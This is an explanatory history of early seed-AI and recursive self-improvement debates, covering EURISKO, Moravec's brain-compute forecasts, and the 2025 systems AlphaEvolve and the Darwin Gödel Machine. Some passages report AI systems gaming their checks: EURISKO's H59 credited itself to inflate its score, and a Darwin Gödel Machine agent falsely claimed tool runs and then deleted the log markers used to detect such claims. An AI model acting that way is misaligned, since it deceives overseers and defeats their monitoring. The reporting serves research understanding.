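# Early debates about seed AI: hardware, small teams and the speed of takeoff

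## What seed AI meant and who argued about it

A seed AI is a computer program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, and so get better at redesigning itself. From the mid-1990s to 2008, a loose group of programmers, academics and futurists argued over whether anyone could build one soon and what would happen if they did. They argued mostly on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4.

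The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was twenty when he defined it for the Extropians. In the post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. He wrote that this would end when the program either reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology, with which it could presumably build better hardware.

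This loop is recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished it from two more limited kinds of self-modification. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to evade detection changes itself without improving. A program that tunes its own settings does improve, but its gains soon run out. Yampolskiy's example is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the next by 3%, and after a few more there would be no further gain. A recursively self-improving system would have to keep improving its ability to improve itself, and might replace its whole design several times. Much of the argument was about whether a seed AI would behave like that or like the optimiser.

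### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

The idea of a machine that designs its successor is much older than the term "seed AI". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reckoned that a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to advance explosively then, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

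The version everyone on the lists knew came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

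Good's date was wrong. His argument is harder to dismiss, but it proves less than it seems to. It starts with a machine that is already better at design than any human, whereas a seed AI starts out worse than the best human designers and has to overtake them, probably with their help. Good also left open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design. And the ability to build a mind does not guarantee the ability to build a better one. J. S. Hall pointed out that if humans can create an AI that is their equal, it follows that the AI could create another equal, but not that either could go on improving without limit. Good himself had written in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

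Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. AI enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain.

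Vinge saw four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his dates largely on the steady growth of computer power, which every route except the biological one depended on. But he didn't think hardware would be enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

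He also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that in this case there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

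### Hardware, people and speed

The debates that followed often conflated three questions: how much hardware a seed AI needs, how many people it takes to build one, and how fast it improves once it works. The answers are related. If a desktop computer is enough, a handful of people can afford to try. If computers are already far more powerful than an efficient AI needs (a hardware overhang), better software can use the spare power immediately. But someone can hold almost any combination of views. A seed AI might run on a home PC and still take thousands of programmers to write, or three people might write one in a year and then find that it improves very slowly.

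The usual, if rough, measure of hardware was MIPS, or million instructions per second. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, warned that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the chip's design, and is of little use for comparing very different systems. Hans Moravec, whose paper was under discussion, replied that the standard tests for computers usually agreed to within a factor of two. His reply shows that computers can be compared with each other, but doesn't address comparing a computer with a brain, which is a very different system.

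Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the power available to a single AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS, about what a fast desktop PC could do. The biggest supercomputers managed a few million MIPS, several thousand times as much, and cost tens of millions of dollars. The fastest was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which TOP500 (1998), a ranking of supercomputers, lists at 1,338 billion arithmetic operations per second on a standard test. TOP500's *ASCI Red* page shows that it ran on 9,152 Pentium Pro processors, a type of chip also used in ordinary PCs.

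How long that gap would last depended on Moore's law, the observation that computer power grows exponentially. People often cited it but meant different things by it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted that it would double every two years from then on. By the 1990s people usually quoted eighteen months, and the latest figures then suggested twelve. Moore had also been describing the number of components on a chip, not its speed. Bostrom proposed using the name for growth in computing power per dollar, which mattered most to forecasters.

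The choice of doubling time matters a great deal over a few decades:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1,000 times | 20 years |
| 18 months | about 100 times | 30 years |
| 24 months | about 32 times | 40 years |

By the same arithmetic, a desktop PC would match the 1998 supercomputers in about 13 years at the fastest rate and about 25 at the slowest. Two people could therefore agree on how much power a seed AI needed and still differ by decades on when it would be affordable. Bostrom trusted the trend to hold for only about fifteen years.

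The number of people needed is a separate matter, as an exchange in March 1998 shows. Moravec had argued that AI advances as fast as its researchers get better computers. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether he would therefore fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14.

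Moravec didn't think the ten would succeed. He argued that AI would take a great deal of trial and error, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model still lacked its most important part, a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given machines would produce. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither of them had data for such a rule. In this model, hardware sets the earliest possible date, and whether anyone is ready by then depends on the supply of ideas. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law would not solve.

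The question of speed arises only once the program works. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too fast for the rest of the world to adjust, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades and many actors advance together. People on the lists used these words more loosely. In April 2002 someone posting as spike66 described the hardest takeoff they knew of, in which an AI writes all the remaining software in the last few minutes and then moves everyone into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: singularity logic loop* that any real superintelligence could do that, but that doing it to people against their will would violate "Friendliness", his standard for how an AI should treat them.

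The founding texts did little to settle the matter. Good and Vinge both expected rapid change, but neither calculated how rapid it would be. Good imagined fields such as medicine making giant strides every month. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humans among the animals, for what the world would look like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two".

### The lists and the people on them

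The Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, started the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, reports about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from Mars and cryonics to AI and politics. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) admired the list's "continuous sheen of futurism" but reported a repeated complaint that its members rarely discussed what to do now.

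SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was narrower. Its first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The list was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects. That probably kept the discussion moving, but it must also have made the basic assumptions harder to question.

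Yudkowsky argued as a programmer with a theory of how minds work. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at seventeen. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided intelligence into five layers, with code at the bottom and deliberation at the top. Hanson was a health policy scholar at Berkeley in 1998 and later taught economics at George Mason University. He tended to ask what a claim about AI implied for budgets, workers and growth. He also organised the best-documented debate of the period, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), gathering written comments from thirteen people before opening the subject to the whole Extropians list.

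Max More, a philosopher who had co-founded the Extropy Institute, questioned the lists' hopes as an insider. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts of lizard-level to human-level robots on his decades of trying to make machines see. Biographical details are scarcer for two other participants, Eugene Leitl and a correspondent named Brown. Leitl, one of the 34 people Hanson invited to comment in 1998, wanted to evolve an AI instead of writing one by hand.

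Their posts are odd evidence. The archives stamp each one with the date and time, so we can usually tell who made an argument first and who was answering whom. The writers were also franker than people tend to be in print. When Hanson complained that Moravec's paper ignored obvious objections, Moravec cheerfully agreed that it was a popular chapter and said he was better at making up ideas than fighting for them. But no reviewer checked the arithmetic before a post went out, and some remarks that look like claims are jokes. In the 2002 thread about simulations, for example, Yudkowsky wrote "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years" to tease a reader who had wondered whether we already live in a simulation.

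Authors also changed their minds, sometimes completely. Bostrom added four postscripts to his 1998 paper over the following decade. In the post that defined seed AI, Yudkowsky wrote that he certainly wasn't worried about it becoming a nemesis of humanity. The Singularity Institute later warned that an AI could endanger people without malice, simply because humans need scarce resources to survive. A post from 1999 can therefore be a poor guide to what its author believed even a few years later.

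## EURISKO, an early program that rewrote its own rules

The early debates had very little experimental evidence, and much of it came from one program. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO (Greek for "I discover") in 1976 and ran it on problems from war games to chip design in the early 1980s. Some of its rules could change its other rules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it "the best existing example of a seed AI". Others cited it as evidence that self-improving software always stalls.

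### AM and the shortage of good rules

Lenat wrote EURISKO to fix a problem with AM (Automated Mathematician), a program he had written for his doctorate. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't always work. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile based on an interview with Lenat, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, and had no particular goal. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another recommended looking for extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

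In one hour-long run, AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons later recalled in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that roughly half were reasonable mathematics. The share of good concepts then fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and AM started defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and AM was now working on numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the success rate rose slightly. But he couldn't keep doing that for every new field, so he wanted a program that would find its own. Lenat (1982) named the study of heuristics "heuretics", and one of its main questions was where new heuristics come from.

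### How the program changed its rules

EURISKO stored its knowledge as units, records made up of named slots. Lenat's main paper on the program, *EURISKO*, shows the unit for a weapon called the energy gun. Its slots held the categories the gun belonged to, the damage it did, who had created the unit and when, and a Worth score between 0 and 1,000. The gun's Worth started at 500. Many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Ships that relied on them kept losing, and the score fell to 100.

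The program took its work from agendas, which were lists of tasks ranked by priority, and ran in three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes to days. Within that topic, the middle loop picked the highest-priority task, such as finding examples of a concept. The inner loop then ran the heuristics relevant to the task. A heuristic could create a concept, fill in a slot or add another task to an agenda. EURISKO also recorded how long everything took and whether it worked, so that other heuristics could look for patterns in the records.

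Heuristics were units too. Each had one slot for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, another for a slower test of whether it really was, and several for the actions to take. A heuristic could therefore work on any heuristic, including itself, just as it could on a number or a gun. One rule was to look for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. The rule fitted that description itself, and when EURISKO applied it to itself, the result was a new rule, which was to look for *extreme* specialisations of things that *usually* just take up time. Lenat and his co-authors judged the new rule useful.

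Lenat describes a longer chain of changes to a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and a general heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda. Another heuristic then made a copy of H12 whose quick test joined its conditions with OR instead of AND. The copy passed its quick test much more often, since any one condition was now enough. But it was relevant no more often than the original, and the test took about as long to run, so EURISKO deleted it.

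EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Others banned generalising the quick test and changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results in detail. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

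This is the kind of self-improvement a seed AI needs, because the program ended up slightly better at changing its own rules. But it is a tiny step, because EURISKO learned by trial that only one kind of edit was bad, out of a great many.

### War games and microchips

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so nobody could search all possible designs. EURISKO started with 146 hand-written concepts describing the game and a fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most human players favoured. It changed the fleet, simulated a battle between different versions, and tried to turn the reasons one version won into design rules. This took about 1,300 hours of computer time.

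The most general rule EURISKO produced was that the best value for almost any parameter is nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one allowed. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with lots of small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5 out of 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although Lenat had never played the game.

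Many of its tricks exploited loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat readily admitted that the program had learned about the rulebook but probably little about real naval design.

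The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, Johnson reports, announced the final version about a week in advance. EURISKO won again. They told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time, so he stopped entering. A regional tournament in February 1982 was perhaps a better test of whether the program had learned anything, since the organisers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days before it. One limited each battle to forty exchanges of fire, and another based victory on the cost of the damage. EURISKO applied its nearly-extreme rule and designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. Its fleet had forty of them, one to lose in each exchange, and it won. The first winning fleet had taken a month of nightly runs and this one took two days, so the rules from the earlier work saved time, at least within the same game.

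Lenat credited about 60% of the tournament win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, adding that "neither party could have won alone". Each morning he went through the night's output, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. The program came up with all the unusual designs but didn't always rate them properly. In one simulated battle, a fleet lost everything except a small lifeboat that no weapon could hit. Lenat and colleagues write that EURISKO underrated the lifeboat, and that they made sure to include one in the tournament fleet. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that the lifeboat could hold the line indefinitely while the rest of the fleet made repairs, and the opponent surrendered. Lenat gives no results for a run without his daily pruning, so the 60/40 split is only his estimate.

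Lenat, William Sutherland and the Stanford engineer James Gibbons used EURISKO to design three-dimensional chips, a technology so new that there were no experts to copy. They represented a device as a stack of tiles made of metal, insulator or various kinds of silicon. Without heuristics, EURISKO produced a small device every 0.9 seconds, and nearly all of them were worthless. With about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per device, but one in ten was valuable.

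The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper gives the success rate of the unguided search as both one in 10,000 and less than one in a billion. At one in 10,000, finding a valuable device would take two and a half hours, compared with five minutes using heuristics, a thirtyfold gain. At one in a billion, it would take about 28 years.

A single heuristic, which made designs more symmetrical, produced six valuable devices among its first twelve. One could compute two logical functions at once, and Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982. He had already invented another of the twelve. The symmetry heuristic came from a general set that EURISKO had used in other fields, so these results are better evidence that good heuristics are valuable than that EURISKO could invent them.

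### Why it stalled

A seed AI has to improve its own code, and EURISKO was bad at this. About half of its functions had units describing them, so its heuristics could edit them. It discovered, for example, that EQ, a fast test in the programming language Lisp for whether two things are the same object, was a special case of the slower test EQUAL, and it tried swapping one for the other throughout its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as data so that EURISKO could rewrite it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's inadequate mastery of programming.

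One of these self-inflicted bugs affected the chip work. EURISKO stopped checking the edges of its designs properly and treated the right-hand edge as if it joined the left-hand edge upside down, as on a Möbius strip. It then reported a very compact memory circuit that would have worked on such a surface.

Its scoring system had a different problem. An early machine-made heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat couldn't see why, so he monitored it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was difficult to prevent because the heuristics could change any safeguard Lenat wrote, and he eventually had to put a small part of the program off limits to them.

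*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gave a more general explanation based on how the programs represented their concepts. According to Lenat's own paper, AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that every member was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that definition produces another sensible concept. AM worked by making small changes to these short programs, and a surprisingly large share of the results happened to mean something in mathematics.

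As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small edits stopped working. Heuristics were even harder to edit, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and when Lenat first let them edit each other the results were terrible. He solved this by splitting them into more and more specialised slots. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

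But this solution needs a new vocabulary for every subject, one in which short descriptions are likely to be useful. EURISKO could extend a vocabulary, and on average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, but it couldn't create a vocabulary from nothing. It needed 146 concepts to play Traveller and about 200 for mathematics, where 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. According to the wiki at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Lenat started Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge, because EURISKO needed new concepts and heuristics entered for every subject.

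Ken Haase, at MIT, rebuilt parts of both programs and found a related fault. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to find more. AM's most impressive step, from sets to numbers, did not meet this condition. A heuristic converted all lists of the same length into one standard list, and Lenat, not AM, named these standard lists "numbers". The heuristic, which AM used only once, could recognise only a few fixed kinds of pattern and could do nothing further with the standard lists it had made.

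Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were somewhat obscure. Most of the evidence about EURISKO also comes from Lenat, who built it, though he was unusually open about its failures.

### A near miss or a dead end

Yudkowsky found EURISKO encouraging. He regarded it as the only attempt anyone had made at a complete artificial mind, and thought "it did pretty well", so there was no long history of failure to explain. He thought EURISKO already had most of the machinery of a seed AI and mainly lacked the ability to program, which was the focus of his 1999 plan. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter and wanted to give AI a "codic cortex", a built-in sense for source code like the one the visual cortex provides for images. It would start out as an intelligent debugging tool. He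 expected that matching EURISKO would be enough for the first stages.

According to Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, many researchers in AI and cognitive science drew the opposite lesson and called the idea that a machine could go on improving itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Every attempt so far had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. AM and EURISKO were the usual examples, which Hall thought ironic, because they had come closest to the kind of learning that people wanted. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, had stalled in the same way.

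Hall accepted this record but didn't think it applied to every possible machine. He argued that evolution also searches by trial and error and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Science as a whole also keeps learning, even though individual scientists get stuck in their ways. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so takeoff would be slower than some people feared. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field.

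EURISKO's record fits both readings. To decide between them, someone would have to put a much better programmer into a similar loop. In 1998, Yudkowsky, More and Hanson argued in terms of bottlenecks about the further question of what makes one gain lead to the next.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

As late as 2015, Yampolskiy wrote that recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical and that no working software was known to exist. Two systems from 2025 came much closer to the experiment needed to follow up on EURISKO. In place of EURISKO's hand-written editing rules, both use a large language model that learned to program from vast amounts of existing code.

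Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become starting points for further edits. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

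The training result forms a loop because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose its edits, but the loop is weak. Saving 1% of the training time makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train and doesn't by itself make it better at finding the next saving. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said each turn of the loop took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to a seed AI. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI also released it in May 2025. Each of its coding agents combines a language model with scaffolding, which is the set of tools, instructions and procedures the model uses. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, and the agent examines a task it failed and rewrites its own scaffolding. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems. Any agent that can still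 edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower, because a bad change sometimes leads to a good one later.

Over 80 steps the best score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, and the best score on Polyglot, another programming test, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files, for example, and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did less well. This suggests that the agents were getting better not only at the tests but also at improving themselves, which Yampolskiy's definition requires.

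The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence for the hopeful reading of EURISKO. Lenat's program broke its control loop whenever it edited that loop, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can program well, repeatedly made useful changes to its own code. Hall's guess that programming ability would come late was wrong. But the system's language model never changed, and better scaffolding can get only so much out of the same model. To go much further, the agents would have to build better models, and separate tests are needed to show whether AI can do that kind of research.

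| System | What it changes | Measured gains | What people supply or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, its slots and some of its own code | Two national tournament wins; with heuristics, one valuable chip design in ten | Concepts for each subject, protected code, daily pruning |
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | 23% faster training component; 1% less training time for Gemini | The scoring test, the search procedure, the language model |
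| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffolding | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot | The tests, the rules of the archive, the language model |

People still write the scoring tests in both of the newer systems, and an agent in one of them has exploited its test, much as H59 exploited EURISKO's scoring. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes claimed to have run tools when they hadn't, and set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. They detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agents' logs, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

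## Moravec's forecast of machines at lizard, mouse, monkey and human level

Lenat thought EURISKO stalled because of how it represented its knowledge. Hans Moravec's explanation for AI's slow progress in those decades was simpler. He thought researchers' computers were only about as powerful as an insect's nervous system. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when cheap machines would match it, and predicted that robots would pass through stages resembling a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before reaching human level. The versions of this forecast he published from 1991 to 2000 included dates and numbers, so they are easier to check than most claims of the period.

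### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with a piece of the nervous system whose job he understood. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before it sends anything to the brain. It reports edges and movement in about a million small patches of the scene, roughly ten times a second. Moravec had spent years writing programs that find edges and movement in video, and he knew that an efficient program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. So a computer doing the retina's job would need:

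1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS. In his 1998 paper, he estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The following year, in *Rise of the Robots*, he compared weights instead. He left out the retina's light-sensing cells and counted only the 0.02 grams of tissue that processes the image. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that tissue, and he rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS.

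This figure assumes very good software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec agreed that this probably wasn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was thinking of programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would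 explain why the two were so evenly matched.

This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than Moravec thought, his efficiency would be one in three thousand, which seems no less plausible. Moravec put people's general calculating ability at under a millionth of one MIPS.

### Testing the scaling step

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose during the decade, while his estimate for the retina stayed much the same. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, also gave the retina a billion computations per second, but gave the whole brain only ten trillion, a tenth of his later estimate. The difference came entirely from how many retinas' worth of computing he thought a brain contained. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called scaling up from the retina to the brain a "risky extrapolation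 that must serve until something better emerges".

Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, criticised the same step. He wrote that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit in much more computing. He also preferred to count neurons. By his figures the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small. But at 1,000 MIPS per retina, those ratios give 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate ten to a hundred times too large. Moravec didn't mention this discrepancy in his published reply.

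Moravec defended volume as a better guide than the number of neurons, arguing that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size, and that a single neuron with 10,000 connections might do as much as 50 neurons with 50 connections each. He accepted that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack its circuits unusually tightly. In that case, his estimate for the brain was too high. But the same constraints may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, in which case the estimate was too low.

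*Brain limits*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, also estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by the number of nerve cells. It assumes that the retina performs ten times as many operations as Moravec did, but that the brain is only 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. This gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, with Moravec's 1991 figure in the middle.

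At least one neuroscientist has since been sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on how hard the brain would be to simulate. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister saw nothing particularly simple about the retina compared with other neural circuits. It probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

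### Counting signals instead

The other common method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. Sandberg also tried this. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 100 million columns and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others and that each connection carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this came to 10 billion MIPS, or 10^16 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was a poor method, because the useful work a circuit's switching does depends heavily on how the circuit is wired, and he wrote that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

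Bostrom used both methods to get a range. His upper end assumes 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal, or roughly 10^17 operations per second. For the lower end he took Moravec's 10^14. He doubted that the true figure could be much above his upper end, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so much of the activity is redundant. He expected the cortex to be, if anything, more redundant than the retina, since evolution has probably optimised simple jobs like finding edges more thoroughly than thought.

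The most thorough later study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and relied mainly on counting signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimated that each receives a signal only 0.1 to 1 times a second, far less often than Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed. He allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and other complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

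Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it may do more than detect edges and movement. Some recent models of retinal neurons need much more computing power than Moravec estimated.

Carlsmith also discussed a result that suggests a much higher figure. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of one realistically simulated neuron from the cortex. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, since a smaller network might do as well, and predicting exactly when a cell fires may be much harder than performing the cell's function.

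| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate, 1991 | 10^13 |
| Moravec's retina estimate, 1998 to 2000 | 10^14 |
| *Brain limits*, retina scaled by number of nerve cells | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Sandberg's count of signals between columns, 1998 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom's range, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith's count of signals through synapses, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Moravec's estimate, which he based on half a millimetre of tissue, has therefore held up quite well. It is a tenth of the figure that Carlsmith thought probably sufficient, and well inside his range. An error of this size matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because if computers double in power every year, being wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by just over three years, and being wrong by a factor of a thousand moves it by ten. All of these estimates are for a brain. A seed AI might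 need much less computing power, which people on the lists argued about in 1999.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec claimed that AI keeps pace with its researchers' computers. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, and AI didn't improve nearly as much. His explanation was that the computing power behind a typical AI program had barely changed. Around 1960 the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, which managed a good fraction of one MIPS. As funding shrank they bought cheaper machines, and by the mid-1980s they were using $10,000 workstations that did about 1 MIPS.

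After 1990 prices stopped falling and the power of each machine began to double every year. Researchers then began to solve old problems. In 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V used a 25-MIPS laptop to drive itself more than 95% of the way across the United States. Programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS computers had relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but at 100 MIPS such programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

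Chess is probably Moravec's best evidence. For the publicity, computer companies had lent chess programmers their most powerful machines since about 1960, so chess programs were not limited to 1 MIPS for thirty years as other AI programs were. They improved steadily, from hopeless play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

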